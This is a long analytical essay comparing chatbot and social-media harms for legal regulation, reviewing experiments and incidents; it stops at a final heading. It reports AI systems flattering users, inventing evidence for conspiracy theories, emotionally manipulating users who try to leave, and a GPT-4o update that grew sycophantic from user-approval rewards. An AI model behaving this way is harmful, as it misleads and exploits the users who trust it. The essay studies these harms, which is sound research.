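When a feed company learns that a video is dangerous, it can delete the video so that other users don't see it. A chatbot writes each reply when a user asks for it, so deleting a harmful reply from one user's conversation doesn't stop the chatbot from giving the next user a similar one in slightly different words. A duty to take material down promptly, which is central to laws written for social media, therefore does little to protect chatbot users.

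The law needs a different rule, one that limits how often a chatbot produces bad replies. Suppose testers find that 1 in 200 replies to a distressed teenager encourages her to withdraw from her friends. If she gets about 20 replies an evening, or 280 in a fortnight, and each carries the same independent risk, the chance that she gets at least one such reply is 75%. A regulator could set a maximum rate for a whole conversation and require the provider to test for it before release and after each update.

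Some precautions are also cheaper for a chatbot provider because the chatbot generates its replies. A feed can recommend a thoughtful video about break-ups only if somebody has made one, whereas a provider can train its chatbot to give a thoughtful answer to everyone who asks, at little extra cost per user. This lowers B, the burden of taking precautions in Hand's formula, so a court should more readily find that a provider who took no such precautions was careless.

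### When no single message does the harm

Lawyers and researchers have started to write about relational harm, which builds up through conversation and cannot be traced to one message. Beth's second fortnight is an example. Existing procedures are poorly suited to it. Under notice-and-action systems, a user reports an item and the company assesses it. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* points out that this assumes there is an identifiable item whose removal stops the harm.

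The same problem arose first with feeds, as Molly Russell's inquest showed. But a stranger can judge what one of Beth's videos is about by watching it, whereas they would need to read the previous eight days of conversation to tell whether "it's fine to protect your peace" is good advice.

This weakens a negligence claim, because Beth's lawyers could not easily prove breach or causation. She may have turned to the chatbot because she was already isolated. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) raises this possibility about assistants in general.

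Regulators should examine whole conversations. Li and colleagues suggest testing whether a chatbot becomes steadily more certain about something unresolved, such as whether Beth's boyfriend cared, or whether it brings up a weakness she revealed in one context when she is talking about another. They also want users to be able to complain about a sequence of replies without identifying one offending sentence. A regulator could impose these practical requirements without proving what happened to any particular child.

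### Adaptation at every turn

Beth might object that her boyfriend once sat with her in hospital all night. Unlike a feed, a chatbot can respond that people sometimes do such things out of guilt, and if she doubts that too, it can give another reply.

Li and colleagues call this "feedback-loop tightening" and give four reasons to expect it. A chatbot can rewrite the message instead of choosing among existing ones. It can use the meaning of what someone writes, including their fears. It may have a memory. And people use the same assistant for many parts of their lives, so the software that helps with Beth's essay also has notes about Jess. They present this as a hypothesis about design and do not claim to have shown that conversations influence people more than feeds do, which would require experiments on beliefs and emotions.

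Even as a hypothesis, it strengthens the case for a duty, because it affects what a company can foresee and prevent. A feed company has to guess from viewing times that a user may be young and unhappy. Beth told the chatbot that she was 15 and had stopped sleeping. A provider whose software processes such statements cannot easily argue that it could not have known, and it has another chance to redirect the conversation at every turn.

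But adaptation also makes a chatbot helpful. A provider worried about liability could have its chatbot respond to any mention of sadness by giving a telephone number and refusing to continue, which would protect the company but do little to help Beth. Li and colleagues warn against making assistants confrontational whenever a conversation becomes repetitive. The duty should require the provider to take reasonable care over how the chatbot adapts, while allowing the chatbot to continue the conversation.

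### What outsiders can see

Researchers can study a feed by setting up accounts that pose as teenagers and recording what appears, as the Molly Rose Foundation did. They can say what the feed shows, but often not why. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code that X has published. At 13 points they had to stop at a model, service, list or setting that the published code depends on but does not include. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

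A conversation is even harder to study than a feed. Researchers can pose as a user like Beth and see how the chatbot replies, but Li and colleagues caution that simulated distress does not show what happens to real people. Only Beth and the provider can see her actual conversation, so no teacher or friend will come across it by accident, and Beth herself may not know what the software has stored about her.

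Privacy therefore strengthens the case for a regulator with the power to demand data. It also supports shifting the burden of proof to the company. Hilbert proposes that when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts should presume that it was defective and require the company to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Claimants have one advantage over people who sue about feeds, because a chatbot leaves a written record of both sides of the conversation. The Centre for Future Generations notes that families have already used chat logs in their lawsuits against OpenAI.

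Preventing harm also puts privacy at risk, because the provider has to analyse something close to a diary to notice that Beth's conversations are going wrong. Li and colleagues want limits on how much data companies collect for this purpose and how long they keep it. A rule for chatbots needs those limits from the start, since a general instruction to prevent harm could otherwise justify monitoring everything a teenager confides.

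### Asking for an answer and trusting it

Beth asked the chatbot about her boyfriend, but she did not ask her feed for a video about hopelessness. Her request is the best argument for leaving chatbots alone, because people are entitled to seek out opinions, comfort and even bad advice. Brown (2026) argues in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that users' right to receive information may make some forms of chatbot regulation illegitimate. A ban on discussing self-harm, for instance, would also stop someone from asking how to support a friend who is hurting herself. The user's request weakens the case for rules that ban whole subjects, especially for adults.

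A user's request for advice does little to excuse a provider whose chatbot answers carelessly. Patients ask doctors for advice too, and the law requires more of doctors for that reason. Beth's question also had a true answer, even if nobody in the conversation knew it, and she did not ask the chatbot to agree with her regardless of the facts. Some of her later requests were hardly her own. Many chatbots suggest follow-up questions, which the Centre for Future Generations says make it easier to continue the conversation and influence its direction.

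People may also trust a chatbot's answers more than they should. A search engine returns several sources for the user to compare, while a chatbot gives one fluent answer, often in a confident tone. Telling people they are talking to a machine does not always convince them. UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted* describes a study in which a chatbot sent people messages encouraging them to walk more. The researchers had told every participant that it was a chatbot, but some still reported thinking they were texting with a human.

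Trust strengthens the case for a duty of care and suggests what it should cover. The duty could require providers to ensure that their chatbots admit what they cannot know, particularly about people outside the conversation. The reply in which the chatbot asked Beth what happened would meet that standard without denying her anything she asked for.

### The argument that the gap is closing

Some of these differences may not last, because chatbots are acquiring the features of feeds. Memory works like a viewing history, suggested questions partly do the job of autoplay, and some companion apps send the first message. Advertising would take this further. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that social media companies tune their feeds for longer sessions and more return visits because they can sell that attention to advertisers. In late 2025 UC Davis wrote that chatbots did not sell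 products, but added "not yet". A provider that sells advertisements beside its replies has the same reason as a feed company to keep Beth up until one in the morning. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI companions* already says that companions carry many of the risks of social media in a more personalised form.

Feeds are also starting to use language models. Since 2025 X has used its model, Grok, to help moderate, label and rank posts, and Bekavac and Mayer found that this made the system harder to inspect. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that his company is merging language models with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) notes that staff without technical training can steer such systems in ordinary language, but that any gap between what they meant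 and what the system does may become harder to detect. If a feed generated a video for Beth on the spot, no stranger would be to blame for it, and there would be no existing post to take down.

The argument is persuasive about authorship, generation and commercial motive, but weaker about adaptation and requests. A generated video still cannot respond when Beth remembers the night in hospital. If the software lets her reply and answers her, she is using a chatbot, even if the company calls it something else.

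Laws that apply to named types of product are likely to become outdated quickly. Lawmakers could instead attach duties to design features: ranking by predicted engagement, generating replies to personal messages, remembering what users disclose and contacting them first. A service that combined a feed with a chatbot would have the duties attached to both. But a shop's customer service bot may also remember people and generate replies, so the law would need a threshold, perhaps based on how long people talk to the service and how much they confide in it.

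## What experiments show about chatbots and beliefs

Researchers have run many experiments on whether talking to a chatbot changes what people believe, and several on whether feeds do. In a typical chatbot trial, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot for about ten minutes and rate the statement again. A control group talks about something unrelated or has no conversation. The effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' later ratings.

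### Size, training, instructions and personal details

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. They collected 76,977 sets of answers from UK adults. They instructed each model to persuade the participant to adopt a particular position. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. The chatbots shifted opinion by an average of 9.4 points.

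The researchers studied what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. A model that took ten times as much computing power to train was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training could matter more, since two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a reward model that predicted how far each possible reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the open-source models. A model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as one release of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points.

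A chatbot's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A chatbot told simply to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than just telling the chatbot to be persuasive.

Personal details made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's opinion and reasons, and others were also trained on data about age, gender and politics. On average this added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one. This counts against the common fear that chatbots persuade mainly by knowing their users, at least on political questions. It is weaker evidence about someone like Beth, because a short questionnaire reveals much less than two weeks of confiding conversations.

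In the *Science* trials, the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or customised messages over a generic one. The *Science* trials were much larger and so better able to detect a difference of three points, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the size of the advantage as settled.

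### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Of all the claims, 81% were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, or 26 if they initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

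When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly rather than the reason a chatbot is persuasive. A company could therefore make its chatbot less truthful by training it to be convincing, even if no one there wanted to deceive people.

A second set of trials also suggests that volume matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with members of the public, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. Chatbots beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the chatbots produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the chatbots to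 human speed and length, the chatbots' advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A warning that chatbots can make mistakes therefore does little if users cannot tell which statements are wrong.

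Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the chatbot's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, the chatbot raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Voters in three countries

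Elections are a harder test, because many voters have already made up their minds. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the chatbot moved them by 2 to 3 points, a larger effect than that of the average political advertisement, and that about a third of the shift remained a month later.

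The effects were bigger in Canada and Poland, where the samples were about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American. Canadians who talked to the chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the one supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. That gap combines the effects of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions. The pro-Carney chatbot raised his support by 5 points from before the conversation to after it. The pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his by 7.2 points when it could use facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 points when it was instructed to avoid them.

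Vargiu and Nai also report that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, in every country and across models, even though all had instructions to stick to facts. Telling a chatbot to be truthful does not guarantee that it will be equally accurate when arguing for either side.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief fell by about 20% of its starting level, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In September 2026 they issued corrected data, with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and their summary still gives a reduction of about 20%.

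Later trials tested how far the result extends. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the method still worked when its 955 participants thought they were talking to a person. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has tested the method on antisemitic conspiracy theories and attributes the effect mainly to the facts in the chatbot's replies. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a theory that was still forming, with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024.

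Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. The first 1,092 participants talked to a version with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The ordinary version, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, had similar effects, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. When instructed to promote the theory, this version argued for it in 97% of conversations.

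One participant was initially 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation, the chatbot rebutted the false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%. The researchers gave a similar correction to everyone the chatbot had misled. In the first trial, average belief after the correction was almost 6 points lower than at the start. This is encouraging, but nobody arranges a corrective conversation for users outside an experiment.

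The two effects were similar on average, but in the first trial 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. Yet people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half suspected. A regulator that relied on users' complaints would miss much of this harm, since people seldom complain about a conversation they found informative.

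In a third trial, with 818 people, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims in favour of a conspiracy theory that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%, and belief in the theory rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

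These results explain how the same ability can let a chatbot mislead people or correct them. A chatbot changes minds by producing many relevant claims, and people are bad at telling true claims from false ones, so the direction of the change depends on what the chatbot argues for. The remaining 4.6 points are still a concern because someone can build a misleading case from carefully chosen true statements.

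### Experiments on feeds

Changing a feed does not always change opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but their political attitudes did not detectably change, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

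Gauthier and colleagues then ran an experiment on X without the company's help. In summer 2023 they paid American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users' views on policy and current events more conservative. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party did not detectably change.

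Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. The researchers think this is because the ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch. This may also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where the academics had tested only switching the ranking off. A company that turns off ranking after years of use may not undo its effects, so the settings a new user starts with deserve more attention from regulators.

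Another independent team used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in X's feed. This affected how people felt about that party. Ranking can therefore influence feelings even where simply switching between two feeds does not.

### Paid conversations and daily use

In most of these chatbot trials, researchers paid people to talk about a subject the researchers had chosen. This is a weakness because few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about public policy. Nature Asia (2025) also points out that Lin's participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

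Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this objection. They built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for twelve weeks. After the first four weeks, they instructed the assistant to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs, and it did not tell users what it was doing. A comparison group used the same assistant without these instructions, and some people in that group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

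Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by about 1 point out of 100, while a single open conversation moved it by about 12. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by an estimated 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The hidden arguments were rare and short. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the arguments did appear, their median length was 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users in the hidden-persuasion group still found the assistant slightly more biased, on average, and were less willing to recommend it.

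The objection is largely right about the average user's politics. A 12-point shift from a paid conversation doesn't mean that every chatbot user's opinions shift by that much each week. The experiment may even overstate ordinary exposure, because the researchers paid people to have ten conversations a week. But they used cautious instructions and no special training, so a determined company might change opinions more.

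The objection has less force when users raise the subject themselves. During the familiarisation period, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. These discussions had about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. Someone who asks about the same conspiracy theory every night gives a chatbot enough opportunities to influence them without it having to raise the subject. None of these trials followed such a person for months, and an average over thousands of people could easily hide a few who changed a great deal.

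There is less evidence about influence that nobody intended. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots could change people's views on policy by framing a question around certain values, without presenting themselves as persuaders. But the researchers had chosen those values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that lasted two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up. Neither study shows how much an ordinary assistant changes beliefs when no one has instructed it to.

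### Putting the results on one scale

Studies often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle past about 14% of other people, while an effect of 0.034 would move them past about 1%.

| Trial | What participants experienced | Points out of 100 | Standard deviations |
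|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks of X's ranked feed after using the chronological one | No single scale | 0.12 |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | About 1 | 0.034 |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | About 12 | 0.36 |
| Costello and colleagues | One conversation against a conspiracy theory, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 1.06 |
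| Costello and colleagues | One conversation for a conspiracy theory, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 1.19 |

Measured in points, the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories and the one that argued about basic income were nearly equally persuasive. The first looks more than three times as persuasive in the last column because that column uses standard deviations. Costello and colleagues had picked people who were unsure, so participants' starting answers were close together and a standard deviation was only about 11 points, compared with about 34 in the basic income trial. Points are the better guide here, though a point of belief in a conspiracy theory is not the same as a point of support for a policy.

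Comparing feeds with chatbots is harder still. Over a similar period, X's ranked feed moved opinion more than three times as far as the hidden persuasion did, but the feed could affect views on many subjects, while the chatbot had a single target. The X result also comes from people who had been using the chronological feed, who may differ from other users. The experiments support the more limited conclusion that one sustained conversation can move people much further than weeks of a feed, though a feed has many more chances to influence them. Li and colleagues' hypothesis that conversation tightens the feedback loop remains untested, because none of these trials let a chatbot and a user influence each other freely for months and compared the result with a feed.

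### What a provider can foresee

A provider that instructs its chatbot to argue for a false claim can now foresee that many people who hear the argument will believe the claim more, and that training for persuasiveness may reduce accuracy. Providers can measure these effects before release. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of persuasion trial on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and a company could run one on each new version.

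The easiest precaution is to add a sentence or two to the system prompt. In the conspiracy trials, an instruction to be truthful removed about two thirds of the misleading effect and kept most of the corrective effect. In Hand's terms the burden of adding one is tiny, so a provider that omitted it would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care. The researchers offer the instruction only as a proof of concept, and it would not stop a determined person who controls the system prompt. A duty to make chatbots less persuasive in general would be worse, because it would also weaken corrections.

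It is harder to say what a provider should foresee from ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week would receive 10,000 such requests. The provider can't predict which users will ask, but it can be sure that some will, and it can test the answers beforehand. Outsiders can also test them by sending the same questions regularly and checking whether the replies change.

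A claimant could not win a negligence case on foreseeability alone. The law rarely treats a false belief as damage, and an average shift of 13 points does not prove why a particular person came to believe something. A regulator enforcing a statutory duty could act on the average shift, but Parliament would first have to decide which beliefs, if any, the duty should cover.

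## What experiments and incidents show about chatbots and emotions

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not instructed GPT-4o to flatter anybody, whereas researchers in the persuasion trials had instructed chatbots to change people's minds.

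### How the flattering update got through

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. These may separately score whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it, and the company decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

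Giving more weight to users' clicks in training can push a model towards flattery even when the main training signal favours candour. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks count a quarter as much as the main signal, the candid reply wins by 0.925 to 0.825. If they count equally, the flattering reply wins by 1.5 to 1.3.

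Before release, OpenAI's automated tests showed no serious problem, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy, so the testers' unease was the only warning. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". It reduced the problem within days by editing the system prompt, then spent about 24 hours restoring the old model. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release even when user trials look good.

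Since OpenAI published its account in May 2025, any company that trains models on users' approval has been warned of the harm this can cause, which makes that harm easier to foresee. But the account only describes the model's replies and does not measure how they affected people.

### Flattery and other people's side of the story

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases on average. In one post, described by The Decoder, a person had left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o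 called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people to a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot, so that any difference between the groups would come from the replies and not from the kind of person who seeks out flattery. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of conversation. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other, 804 people read about someone else's dispute and answered as if it were theirs, and the effects were two to three times as large.

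Participants also rated the flattering replies as about 9% better, trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again. This helps explain why OpenAI's user trial did not reveal a problem, since a company that tests an update by asking whether people like it will count successful flattery as a good result.

The experiments have limits. Just after the conversation, people reported what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they later apologised. Nobody heard the other party's side, so some participants may have been in the right. The conflicts were deliberately minor. Everyone used a chatbot, so the results do not show that flattery is worse than no advice.

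Still, the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which is a plausible reason for the effect. Some of the harm also falls on people who never used the chatbot, which Ifländer and colleagues call third-party harm. For example, Jess loses a friend if Beth's chatbot persuades Beth that Jess betrayed her.

### Loneliness after a conversation and after a month

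Chatbots can also make people feel better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues measured people's loneliness before and after they either talked to a companion chatbot, talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. In a further trial, the chatbot reduced loneliness consistently over a week. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. People also underestimated how much the chatbot would help them, so some who might benefit may never try one.

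A week is too short to show whether people come to depend on a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 adults for four weeks. Seven of its authors were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and four at OpenAI. The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a subject (a personal question each day, an impersonal one, or anything the participant liked).

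Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did the time participants spent socialising with other people. The trial cannot show that the chatbot caused either change, because every group used one, and the season or the holidays might explain both.

The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence, but they were small. At equal levels of use, people who spoke to the chatbot ended up a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed, with regression coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11 on scales that run up to 4 or 5. Adjusting for use weakens even this result, because voice made people talk for longer and the adjustment removed part of its effect. People assigned personal questions ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who could choose any subject.

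The most widely repeated finding is that heavier users finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. Someone whose marriage was failing that month might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more for the same reason. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

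The two sets of results are compatible. A conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening, while heavy use over months may make it worse. Testing this hypothesis would require randomly assigning people to different amounts of use, including none. In the meantime, the benefits are a reason to be careful with rules that simply limit companionship. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) found in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* that some Reddit users valued chatbots because they were always available, did not judge them and could help them rehearse a difficult conversation.

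Among heavier users in the MIT trial, impersonal conversations were more strongly linked to dependence than open-ended ones. Looking for emotional talk could therefore miss some dependent users.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A rule could target the ways a chatbot prolongs a conversation, rather than set a time limit that would treat all use alike. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. For each app, they ran 200 short chats in which GPT-4o wrote the user's side, then sent a farewell and recorded the reply.

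In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving early, some hinted at something the user would miss, and others described physically stopping the user. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, produced no such replies. With Flourish included, the average is 31%.

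The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 adults said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. When the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, people stayed for 63 seconds.

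People kept talking out of curiosity after the teaser and answered the pushier messages out of anger, not because they were enjoying themselves. In 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

This is good evidence of causation but weak evidence of harm. An extra 82 seconds harms nobody, and the participants had only just met the chatbot. The experiment did not test whether getting the same message every night would make a teenager lose sleep. The better argument for a rule is that these tactics work against a wish the user has just expressed. They also reach the heaviest users most often, because people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, but in more than half of the longest ones.

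Companies have some commercial reason to drop the cruder tactics. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read the messages, and the needy and coercive ones made them want to quit the app and warn others. The teaser, which had kept people longest, had neither effect.

The audit does not show whether the companies designed these replies or the models picked them up in training. A ban on deliberate manipulation might therefore be hard to enforce. A duty of care would not depend on intent, because any provider can say goodbye to its own chatbot a few hundred times and count how often it gives such replies. The example of Flourish suggests that fixing the problem would be a small burden.

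### Delusions in chat logs and medical records

Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment that tries to make people delusional, so the evidence on the most serious harm comes from people who have already become ill. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat histories of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to label the 391,562 messages in the logs.

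More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them. Conversations also tended to last much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

These figures describe conversations that had gone badly wrong, because the researchers sought out people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. The study therefore cannot show how common such conversations are. It also had no comparison group, and chatbots may flatter people who stay well nearly as often. Conversations might run longer after declarations of love because the declarations draw people in, or because people who are already absorbed are more likely to make them.

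Medical records give a better idea of scale. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. According to the notes, chatbot use had contributed to psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality, in 28 patients, or about 1 in 7,700. The chatbot appeared to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases. It appeared to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

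Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used chatbots for ordinary things such as recipes. People may be more vulnerable at that stage, but doctors may also ask new patients more questions about what happened. Clinicians recorded 24 of the cases after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. That timing fits the theory that a sycophantic model did more damage, but growth in chatbot use and publicity could also explain it. Bergson and colleagues say their study design cannot establish causation.

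A Danish team had already searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients, Futurism reports. It found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful, including 11 with worsening delusions, according to PsyPost. Both searches probably missed cases, because chatbot use is recorded only if a doctor asks about it and writes down the answer. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish work, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

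One case shows how hard it is to separate a chatbot's effects from other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. He had also taken drugs that can produce mania. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) tentatively proposes that a person's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. The review *The Parallel Consultation* notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

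Østergaard's advice is compatible with the review's caution, because a doctor can reasonably warn a patient about an unproven risk. Bergson and colleagues want studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs, which could clarify what part the chatbots play.

### Counting users in distress

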